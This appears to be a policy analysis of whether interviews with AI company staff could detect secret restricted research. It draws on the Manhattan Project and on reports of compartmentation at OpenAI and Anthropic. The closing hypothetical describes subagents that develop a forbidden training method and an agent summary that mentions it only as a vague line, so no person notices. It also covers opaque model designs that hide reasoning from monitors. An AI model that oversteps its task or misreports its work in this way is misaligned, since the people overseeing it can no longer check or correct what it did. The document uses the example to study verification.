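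Governments could try to push *d* back up. Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare participation in restricted research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. Better protection might also help, since four of the 30 whistleblowers in the case studies received death threats. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how reports could guide audits while letting each whistleblower credibly deny having made one. Credible denial would be hardest in a very small compartment, where the violator has only a few people to suspect.

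Another weak point is the assumption that each witting interviewee independently has a 30% chance of giving something away. People in the same compartment share a cover story, and perhaps a lawyer who has rehearsed it with them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the story has a flaw that any of them would reveal, and a 70% chance that none of them would give anything away. Interviewing three witting people is then no better than interviewing one. The chance of detection in the targeted example falls from 66% to 30%, and a clean round lowers suspicion to 15% instead of 8%.

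The same problem limits what inspectors gain from repeat rounds. Ten independent rounds of 50 random interviews would have about a 53% chance of catching the five-person project. But someone who hides the project in one interview will probably hide it in the next, so the true figure is likely to be lower. However, interviewing several members of a compartment might reveal more than the formula predicts, because three people can contradict one another more easily than one person can contradict herself.

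Finally, interviews at law-abiding companies can produce false alarms. An engineer may misremember a date, repeat a rumour or mistake lawful work for restricted research, and an interviewee may even testify falsely that a secret programme exists. If each interview had a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, about 40% of law-abiding companies would fail to get a clean round of 50 interviews.

False alarms barely change the meaning of a clean round, because they are about as common at companies that break the agreement as at those that keep it. But they make an alarm much less informative. If the inspectors fear a five-person project and a random round produces an alarm, their suspicion should rise only from 20% to 22%. An alarm from the 30 targeted interviews would raise it to 42%, again assuming that three of the 30 interviewees are witting and that *d* is 30%. The inspectors could reduce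 false alarms by ignoring vague or minor oddities, but they would then miss some real slips, which would lower *d*.

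## Who knew what in the Manhattan Project and later secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. No treaty inspector questioned them, but journalists and members of Congress asked about the project while it was going on, and many workers later described what they had known. The workers' accounts show what honest ignorance was like in a real organisation, and how much people noticed without understanding.

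### How the compartments worked

American uranium research was already compartmented before the Army took it over in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, civilian officials had applied the policy mainly to laboratories. The Army extended it to almost everything under General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and called compartmentation "the very heart of security". Army regulations strictly limited people to the information their jobs required. Staff worked in small teams, each on its own part of the job, and could not inspect other teams' work or discuss it with them.

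The policy also covered paperwork and purchasing. Officials divided the blueprints of the production plants so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. They told commercial firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Once the plants were ready to start, managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so nobody could easily tell what the materials were for.

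Distance separated people too. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Several hundred smaller sites supplied these three. When the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos needed to share results, Groves and the two directors wrote an agreement naming who could share them and listing what they could discuss. The laboratories could discuss the most sensitive matters only when the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, or one designated group leader visited Chicago.

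The project's names revealed little about its work. Time's *Atomic Age*, published after the bombing of Hiroshima, called the official title, the Manhattan Engineer District, "purposely deceptive". Security officers also gave code names to sites, materials and well-known scientists, such as Site Y for Los Alamos, 94 for plutonium and A. H. Comas for the physicist Arthur Compton.

Manhattan Project badges showed how much a person could know. *Security and Secrecy* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) says that construction workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what they needed for their tasks. Senior scientists had white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. At Los Alamos, they could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress.

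Some workers received a false explanation of their work. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who managed the project day to day under Groves, described this in an interview for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project. Trainers at one of the Oak Ridge plants taught new operators, in a formal lesson marked as classified, that they were making a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers. An inspector would have had more trouble with one of these operators than with someone who didn't know what the plant made, because she could have given a detailed, sincere and false account of it. She might also have been reluctant to give that account, because she thought it was the secret.

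Even the most senior people were not told everything. Nichols's staff thought Oppenheimer didn't need to know how they made the seals for one of the uranium plants. The physicist Henry Smyth joked that, since he ran two divisions, the rules did not allow him to talk to himself.

Officials also recruited workers to watch each other. Ray Smith, the historian of Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, describes a reunion of early Oak Ridge residents after the war. One man there said he had to write any talk he overheard about the project on a card and post it to something called the ACME Finance Company. In weeks when he heard nothing, he had to send a blank card. He asked if anyone else had done the same, and about half the people in the room raised their hands.

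### How many people knew the purpose

*Life* magazine's often-repeated estimate, from August 1945, was that probably no more than a few dozen men in the country had known the full meaning of the Manhattan Project, and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved work on atoms. The two groups together would make up less than 1% of the project's peak workforce.

This was a journalist's estimate made within weeks of Hiroshima, too soon for anyone to have surveyed 130,000 people. A few dozen is believable if "the full meaning" is an overview of all the main sites and the plans for using the bomb, but almost certainly too low if it means knowing that the goal was an atomic bomb. Los Alamos alone had more than 2,500 staff by the end of the war, and its white-badge scientists generally knew what they were building, so the number who knew the goal was probably at least in the hundreds.

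Smith estimates that of the more than 22,000 people at the Y-12 plant, only about 100 would have known they were working with uranium, because only the chemists needed to know. Smith seems to have inferred this from people's jobs, so the estimate would miss anyone who guessed. It also counts everyone who knew what the material was, some of whom may not have known what it was for.

Other accounts give the same general picture without numbers. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project* that practically none of Oak Ridge's thousands of employees had any real knowledge of what they were producing. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that many people found out what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. It is safe to say that the great majority did not know, but it is much less certain whether 300 or 3,000 did.

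Suppose *Life* was right that about a thousand people knew the project involved atoms. If inspectors had interviewed 50 workers at random from the whole project, they would have had about an 11% chance of learning this, using the invented 30% chance that someone who knows gives something away. They would have needed about 300 interviews for an even chance. They would have done far better at Los Alamos, provided they had first found out that it existed. If 500 of the 2,500 people there knew about the bomb, which is a guess, 50 random interviews would have had about a 95% chance of revealing it.

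### What people noticed without being told

The women who operated the machines at Y-12 watched a needle and turned a knob when it moved. Wellerstein notes that they were aiming streams of uranium ions without knowing it. Nichols recalled that they produced more than the physicists who had developed the process, because a physicist who saw the needle drift would stop to wonder why. One operator, Gladys Owens, returned to Oak Ridge in 2004 and asked Smith to show her what she had been doing. When he started to explain the controls, she told him that she still didn't know what she had been doing, but that bobby pins would fly out of her hair and stick to the walls.

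Owens could not have told an inspector anything about uranium or bombs. But an inspector who knew some physics would have realised from the bobby pins that the building contained very powerful magnets, and might have guessed what they were for.

Other workers described equally odd things in a radio programme in 1947. A woman in the laundry held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back for another wash if she heard clicking. She was checking for radiation, but learned this only after the war. A man watched two smokestacks for two months and never saw any smoke, because the stacks drew air in. He told his supervisor that something funny was going on, so he was leaving. Workers also saw freight cars arrive full and leave empty.

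People outside the project also learned about it. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, published an article about a "forbidden city" after a holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article and lists what it gave away. Raper named Los Alamos and estimated its size. He correctly identified Oppenheimer as its scientific director, described how mechanics passed unfinished work to one another, and reported that people had heard tremendous explosions. Security officers concluded that he had probably combined local gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had worked at the site, and staff went into Santa Fe at weekends.

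Raper did not work out that the project was building an atomic bomb. The rumours he collected mostly pointed to poison gas, or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Many of his clues were right, but he and the people he spoke to lacked the knowledge to choose between the explanations. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had that knowledge, though he had very few clues. In April 1942 he noticed that American journals no longer contained articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Scientists had stopped publishing to protect the secret, but Flyorov could infer from the missing articles that the research was secret.

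The Manhattan Project's own history recorded more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The National Counterintelligence Center blames carelessness or ignorance for most of the leaks that investigators traced, which suggests that people often gave away pieces of the secret without meaning to. Because of high turnover, around 500,000 people worked on the project over the course of the war, so there was about one investigated leak for every 330 people. Wellerstein thinks the secret survived partly through luck, since many of the pieces were in the open and the Axis powers seem to have done little with them.

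It is harder to say how many workers guessed correctly. Anyone who did had good reason to keep quiet, since officials had warned staff that they could get ten years in prison for disclosing the project's secrets. Surviving stories may therefore make workers seem more ignorant than they were.

### Where the need-to-know rule gave way

At Los Alamos, where the work was hardest, Groves tolerated an openness that he refused elsewhere. Oppenheimer had insisted that his scientists needed weekly meetings to solve difficult problems. To keep information from getting out, Groves relied on a fence, censored mail and isolation from the other sites. Some scientists had arrived without being told about the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, who recruited for the project, remembered telling people that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain when they came. Once inside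 with white badges, they could learn a great deal.

Secrecy at Oak Ridge created a risk of a nuclear accident. Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction by itself if enough of it collects in one place, and less is needed in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting uranium atoms. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling tanks of uranium solution without knowing of this danger. Managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would take, but not that a much smaller amount could be unsafe in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. By Feynman's account, he told the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how the material behaved, and the officers agreed to let him tell them.

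Feynman told this story many years later and enjoyed a good anecdote, so some details may be embellished. But it shows a limit to compartmenting that any violator could run into, because workers can avoid some mistakes only if they know what they are working on.

Scientists also complained that compartments slowed the project down. Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without compartments. He said that people in different compartments each held half of one important idea and never put the halves together. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful in his old job, partly because the compartment policy depressed him. Compton suggested freeing more senior people from the restrictions. James Franck, who worked in Chicago,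 admitted after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that it had wasted talent and time.

Groves believed compartments had made the work faster because people concentrated on their own tasks. Nichols agreed, because he thought a good scientist normally spends half his time keeping up with his field, and he wanted scientists to spend all of their time on the bomb. Nichols and other leaders also travelled between the sites, and when they saw two groups working at cross purposes, they told particular people to meet and sort it out.

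Szilard's 18 months and Groves's gain in efficiency are only opinions, because nobody can rerun the war without compartments. Both sides were also defending their own roles. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that histories of the project have emphasised the scientists' brilliance, while Groves understood that their work was only one of many critical parts. If so, compartments could have suited a project that was mostly construction and manufacturing, even though they frustrated physicists. The two judgements may both be right, Szilard's about the research and Groves's about the industrial work.

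Nichols's point about coordination is the useful part of this argument for an inspector. A project split into many compartments needs people who can see into several of them, or it will make the kind of mistake Szilard described. Those people are few, but they know a lot, and their travel and meetings may leave traces.

### Spies who were already inside

Compartments were meant to keep the secret from foreign governments, but they failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed on material from the same laboratory. Soviet agents also obtained information from the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago.

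Groves's security staff caught some of the spies in Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but did not learn of those at Los Alamos until after it. Aftergood (2014) describes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials said they believed quick action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. They were wrong, even though they ran the compartments, so an organisation's confidence in its own secrecy is poor evidence of how well that secrecy is working. Nichols was more careful when an interviewer asked him about spies at Oak Ridge and Hanford, saying that he knew of none but that this did not mean there had been none. George Koval, a Soviet agent unknown to the public for decades, had in fact worked at Oak Ridge.

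These spies had been through security checks, but Groves could not choose people for loyalty alone. He cleared Oppenheimer, whose friends and relatives included Communists, over the objections of his security officers because he considered him essential. Nichols cleared Franck, a refugee from Germany whom the ordinary process would never have approved. Franck turned out to be loyal, but he led a group of scientists who argued against dropping the bomb on a city without warning.

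The compartments did protect some secrets. When Nichols visited Britain in 1949, he found engineers struggling to build a type of uranium plant that the Americans had built during the war. British physicists had been inside the American plant, but none of them could say how the Americans had made the seals or the barrier, the porous material that separates the uranium. Nichols thought this secret had been kept better than any other because industrial firms handled nearly all the work, and their staff had no interest in publishing papers. Visitors to a site can miss the important part if they have the wrong training or nobody shows it to them.

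The spies are an imperfect guide to what inspectors could expect, because they chose to talk, several of them out of sympathy with the Soviet Union. An employee without such a motive might tell an inspector nothing. But the spies show that people deep inside a closed project will sometimes reveal it to an outsider they trust, and that their colleagues may not notice.

### How officials turned away questions from Congress

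Groves's heavy spending and large land purchases drew the attention of people whose job was to ask about them. In 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, to investigate waste and corruption in defence work. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, the committee began asking in June 1943 about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was preparing to build the Hanford plant. Groves asked Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to intervene. Stimson told Truman that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed not to investigate it as long as Stimson took full responsibility.

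Accounts differ on the details. Nichols remembered that President Roosevelt had asked Truman to stop. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Truman was following money that the War Department had labelled only "Expediting Production". The Department of Energy's version is probably the best guide, because it is the most specific and draws on two official histories.

Truman did not learn about the bomb until he became president in April 1945, even though he had been vice president since January. But from June 1943 he knew there was a secret project near Pasco, and he knew who had asked him not to look into it. If an inspector had interviewed him in 1944, he could have truthfully denied any knowledge of atomic weapons and still have told her where to look and whom to question next.

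Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

By 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next year, too much to hide in the Army's existing budget. Stimson and his colleagues told seven congressional leaders about the bomb, and these leaders got the money approved without telling the other members what it was for. Most members accepted their assurance that the work was secret and necessary.

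Officials talked Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943. In February 1945, having heard rumours of waste, he insisted on an inspection before he would approve more funds. Stimson and another congressman persuaded him to drop his public objections in return for a promise that he could see some outlying parts of the project. In May, Groves and Nichols showed him and four colleagues around Oak Ridge for two days. The congressmen were satisfied that the government had spent the money well.

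Truman and Engel didn't need to know any physics to ask good questions, because they could see that someone was spending a lot of money and buying a lot of land. Truman stopped asking when a man he trusted told him that the country was at war and the work was vital. Engel got further because he could threaten to hold up the money, but even he saw the plants only on a guided tour. A treaty inspector would have less reason to defer to a senior official and, ideally, a legal right to continue. But she might also be told that the work concerns national security or a trade secret, and she would need a way to check that claim.

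### A Soviet laboratory and Iraq's missing weapons

One answer from a junior member of staff can sometimes discredit the official account. In January 1991, British and American experts visited a Soviet virus research institute at Koltsovo, in Siberia. The Soviet Union's declared stock of smallpox virus was in Moscow, and officials did not acknowledge any work with the virus at Koltsovo. During the visit, a member of staff reportedly told one of the experts that the institute was working with smallpox, contradicting more senior people.

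In the Manhattan Project, most workers didn't know what their work was for. At Koltsovo, the employee seems to have known about the work but may not have known, or may have forgotten, that he was supposed to deny it. Compartments can also cause this, because managers can't rely on staff to support a false declaration they haven't been told about, and telling them means more people know it is false. The question also had to come from someone who understood why the answer mattered. Koltsovo is only one case, and it doesn't show how often such a question would work.

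Insiders can also mistakenly believe that secret weapons exist. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no stockpiles, yet some senior Iraqi officials reportedly had believed that the weapons existed and that another part of the government had them. These officials could all have been sincere. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and an official who knew that the regime kept secrets from him could not rule out the weapons just because he hadn't been told of any.

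Compartments can therefore lead honest people to make false accusations. Raper had seen this on a small scale in New Mexico. People gave him the names of drivers whose engines had mysteriously stopped near Los Alamos, but whenever he asked if the driver had told them himself, they said they had heard it from a friend.

False beliefs of this kind could mislead inspectors more than the false alarms in the earlier calculation, which assumed that interviewees made mistakes independently. If ten employees at a law-abiding AI company have heard the same rumour about a secret team, inspectors may mistake their matching accounts for independent eyewitness reports. The more tightly the company restricts information, the harder it is for them to find out that the rumour is false.

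### Where the comparison with AI research fails

The people in the Manhattan Project who did not know its purpose were mainly those who could work from instructions, such as builders, machine operators, laundry workers and suppliers. People who had to solve new problems or make different parts of the project fit together usually learned what it was for. Chemists were in between, since they could hardly handle a material without knowing what it was. Outsiders needed either scientific training or information from several places to come close to the truth.

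But the first group was so large because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which took enormous plants to produce in the 1940s. Wellerstein calculates that Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for roughly 80% of the project's labour and cost. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb for lessons about AI, stresses the "truly vast amount of more mundane work" that it required alongside the scientific breakthroughs. Los Alamos, where most of the people who knew the most about the secret worked, had about 2% as many people as the whole project.

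Restricted AI research might need nothing like Oak Ridge. A violator with a few researchers and a small cluster would leave few of the clues that reached Truman, Engel and Raper. It would have no construction crews to gossip in the nearest town and no uniforms to wash, and it would not have to buy up farmland or ask a legislature for $600 million. Nichols doubted that the United States could ever hide spending of hundreds of millions of dollars in peacetime, but thought it might hide a few tens of millions. The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would cost far less than the smaller sum.

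The small size would also remove most of the people who can truthfully say that they saw nothing. Without its factories, the Manhattan Project would have been something like Los Alamos, where many of the staff knew the goal because they could not have reached it otherwise. Unlike the women at Y-12, many staff at an AI company have the skills to recognise restricted research if they see it, though compartments may keep them from seeing it. A violator would therefore rely less on workers not understanding the work and more on keeping them away from it.

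The war helped Groves in ways that a violator of an AI agreement could not count on. Newspapers agreed to suppress stories, workers accepted secrecy out of patriotism, and members of Congress dropped their questions when Stimson asked them to. The project was also legal, so a worker who guessed its purpose had no treaty violation to report and no inspector to tell. Many who guessed would presumably have been proud of it, whereas an employee who worked out that her company was breaking an international agreement might feel differently. The secret also had to last only about three years, from the start of the main effort in 1942 to August 1945, while an agreement on AI might have to hold for decades.

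## What staff of AI companies can see of one another's work

The value of interviewing an AI company's staff depends on how much of their colleagues' work they see. The fullest evidence is about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and comes from leaks, former employees and the company's replies to them. Less is public about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Evidence from these two companies may not apply to Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence or the leading Chinese developers, whose staff inspectors would also want to interview.

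### Tents and shared code at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to develop projects under a system called tenting. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises that report, only staff admitted to a project could access its code and data, and teams could not talk freely to each other about their work. One of these projects was o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* notes that only pre-approved staff could discuss o1 in shared parts of the office. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separated even senior staff from one another.

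Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 story carried by NDTV, that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. They said anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own jobs. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo lacks critical details of its models, such as the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

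Both reports can be true, because a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest open to its staff. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay on calv.info by an engineer who left the company in mid-2025, describes both practices. He worked in a "giant monorepo" (a single repository holding the code for many projects), but he also called the company very secretive. He wrote that staff communicated almost entirely through Slack, which was divided into several workspaces with different permissions, and that he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally.

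Timing may also explain some of the difference. Staff were already complaining about lax security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and one of the people who spoke to Reuters agreed that OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. But the monorepo still existed in July 2026, when researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into some of OpenAI's systems and reached it.

The sensitivity of the openly visible projects remains in dispute. The people who spoke to Reuters called some of them sensitive, while OpenAI spoke only of where it keeps its "most sensitive" work, and outsiders can't see what it counts as most sensitive. That would matter more to an inspector than how open the company is on average. If OpenAI had a project like Heron, the invented secret effort to make training cheaper, its leaders would surely put it in a tent.

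Even an employee who can open a project's code may never have looked at it. The former engineer remembers three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, circulating before the company chose one to launch. A handful of people would typically start such a project without asking permission. He also found about half a dozen pieces of shared code that did much the same job. An employee who came across Heron's code at a company like that might assume it was another team's experiment and ignore it.

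AI tools make it easier for a curious employee to find things. Reuters points out that the monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now search it. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If that is right, a person with ordinary access could learn a lot about matters outside his job, but only if he searched for them.

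### Training methods at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's compartments in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic had found changes to its models' design that made training more efficient. Amodei called them compute multipliers, because each has the same effect as owning more chips. In the months before the interview, the company had begun telling people about a multiplier only if they needed to know. A very small number of staff could therefore leak all of these secrets, and a larger number could leak one. He compared the arrangement to those of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

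Compute multipliers closely resemble the training methods that Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict. So Anthropic was already applying need-to-know rules in 2023 to the subject inspectors would most want to ask about. An employee who knew of one multiplier could have described it but might not have known how many others there were.

Some of these secrets are also very small. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A company can easily keep a few lines from most of its staff, but anyone who reads them can remember them. Somebody also has to put them into the code that trains the next model, and the engineers who run that training would presumably see them, even if nobody explained why they work.

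Amodei's description is three years old, and Anthropic may be more open in practice than he suggested. In late October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included business contacts and basic user account records. Neither statement shows how many employees could read those channels. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

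### The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (the date is from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

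Models like o1 write out much of their reasoning, so people can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The three researchers had been warning colleagues about possible new designs, which they feared would make models more capable but hide more of this reasoning. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

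In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says that the breach went beyond what the three researchers have described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had done.

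All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

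Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the case shows that OpenAI treats the design of its models as a secret worth searching personal phones for. Anthropic also treats model design as secret in its arrangement with METR, whose staff will work inside the company. It told employees to share information with them but made an exception for "model architectures". An inspector who asked about new designs would therefore be raising the subject that staff at both companies are most strongly warned not to discuss.

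Yet concern about the new designs had spread well beyond the people building them. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid opaque designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen OpenAI staff, including Pachocki. If inspectors had interviewed OpenAI's safety researchers that August, they would probably have learned that there was something to ask about. But a company that was breaking an agreement would probably keep its safety researchers further from such work, since they would be among the most likely to object.

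Wang's account also suggests that people can have access to a compartment by accident. If she is right, she could read an executive's email for almost a year after asking for that access to be removed. People in her position could be very useful to inspectors, but they might have to admit reading something they shouldn't have.

The firings may have made remaining staff less willing to talk. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. OpenAI had already fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. A treaty could give staff a legal right to answer an inspector's questions,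 but employees who aren't sure what counts as a trade secret will tend to say less than they are allowed to. In the earlier calculation, this would lower *d*, the chance that someone who knows about a violation gives it away.

### Why companies are closing off more of their work

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets from their own staff, most obviously the risk of espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company said he had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, which means that everyone at the company could read the details he took.

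Competitors can also get secrets by hiring the people who know them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports. They all declined, though Meta later hired others from OpenAI. Researchers who leave still know what they learned, so a company has some reason to limit how much each of them learns.

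Companies also tighten their rules in response to threats that compartments would do little to stop. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on ChatGPT's output. Restricting what OpenAI's teams could see of one another's work could not have prevented that, since DeepSeek would have needed only answers that any user could get.

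Compartments also slow the work down. One person told the Financial Times that under tenting "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks AI leaders can't give up speed for security while competition is so tense. Leo Szilard made a similar complaint about the Manhattan Project, but AI companies may loosen compartments sooner than Groves did because their rivals may overtake them within months.

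OpenAI seems to be tightening its security. One person told Reuters that an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. If other companies do the same, inspectors will meet more people who know little about their colleagues' work, including at companies that are keeping the agreement.

### Who would notice a hidden project

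The people with the widest view of research are probably those who allocate computing power. Chen said that every month or two he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. OpenAI's research organisation had about 500 people at the time, so many of the projects must have been very small unless most people worked on several. Someone who helps prepare such a list could tell an inspector which projects nobody seemed able to explain.

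A hidden project could be missing from the list or appear on it under a false description. Chen said staff try to make "backroom deals" for chips, which suggests that some computing power changes hands informally. He also said OpenAI uses more computing power on exploratory research than on training the models it releases. Among so many experiments, another small one would hardly stand out, though a full-scale test would.

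Staff who manage the hardware have different information. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager for Compute Infrastructure* describes a role that tracks all the chips entering the company's fleet and when they will arrive. The person in that job might notice that chips had gone somewhere unexpected, but would not necessarily know what anyone ran on them.

People who approve budgets could notice a bill for a rented cluster that no known team was using. Few people may see such bills, since the former engineer recalls that OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than other information. He also describes nearly every other cost as a rounding error compared with the cost of chips. Neither the salaries of Heron's five researchers nor the cost of a small cluster would stand out in the total.

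Maintainers of shared code can see what each team adds to it and which teams ask for changes. They might not be able to open a tented project's restricted repository, but the project would probably still use some of the company's common tools, and its members might ask for a feature that no declared project needs. The former engineer said the best research managers connected many separate lines of research and combined them in one large training run. Such managers might also recognise an improvement that none of their teams had produced.

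Security staff may know the most about who belongs to which compartment, because someone has to grant and check access. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report that OpenAI's security team investigates leaks with a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. When the team gives it a news article, it suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. The report relies on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker. But if it works roughly as described, the team could find traces of a hidden project that almost nobody else could see. The team also investigates colleagues who talk to outsiders, so a violator would have good reason to staff it with loyal people.

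The earlier example of targeted interviews assumed that three of the 30 people who control budgets and computing power would know about a violation. That seems reasonable for a large training run, which needs chips that other teams want. It may be too optimistic for Heron's first experiments, because a few researchers could run them on chips they already had. The best person to interview might then be whoever set up the researchers' private repository.

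## What staff know of research done by AI agents

An engineer who writes her own code has seen every line and can describe it to an inspector. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff working this way from 2021 to 2023. They then began asking chatbots for short snippets of code and copying them into their own files, so a person still handled every piece. From 2025, coding agents could write and edit whole files by themselves. An engineer can now be responsible for code that neither she nor any colleague has read.

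### One request, followed to its summary

The fictional company behind Heron also does lawful work. Suppose an engineer there, who has never heard of Heron, looks after the service that answers customers' questions. On Monday she asks a research agent to cut the cost of each answer by a fifth without lowering its quality. She chose this goal herself, and it breaks no promise the company has made.

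The agent writes a plan with eight ideas and gives each one to a subagent (an agent started by another agent). One idea is to train a smaller model to imitate the current one. That would be lawful with a known training method, so the engineer sees nothing worrying when she skims the plan.

Over the next two days the subagents write 6,000 lines of code. Most of it stays in folders that only the agents use. The engineer can open these folders, but she plans to read only the code that will go into the customer service.

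At night the subagents run 200 experiments, and the engineer's screen shows their chip use and progress. The small model does badly at first, so the subagent working on it tries other ways of training it. One reaches the same quality with half the usual number of operations. The company promised not to look for this kind of method, and no person has seen it.

On Thursday the first agent compares the results, drops six of the eight ideas and writes a one-page summary. The small model answers as well as the old one and costs 22% less to run. A line near the bottom of the summary reads that the agents "adjusted the training procedure to improve quality". A colleague reviews the 300 lines of code that will go into the service, which load the finished model and contain nothing about how the agents trained it. The engineer approves the change and moves on to her next request.

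If an inspector asks her the following week whether she knows of any research on training methods, she will truthfully say no. She can say exactly what the project was for, and roughly when the experiments ran and on how many chips. But she doesn't know the method, even though she read a sentence about it. The programmer who wrote a routine for Heron, by contrast, knew every line of her code but not what it was for.

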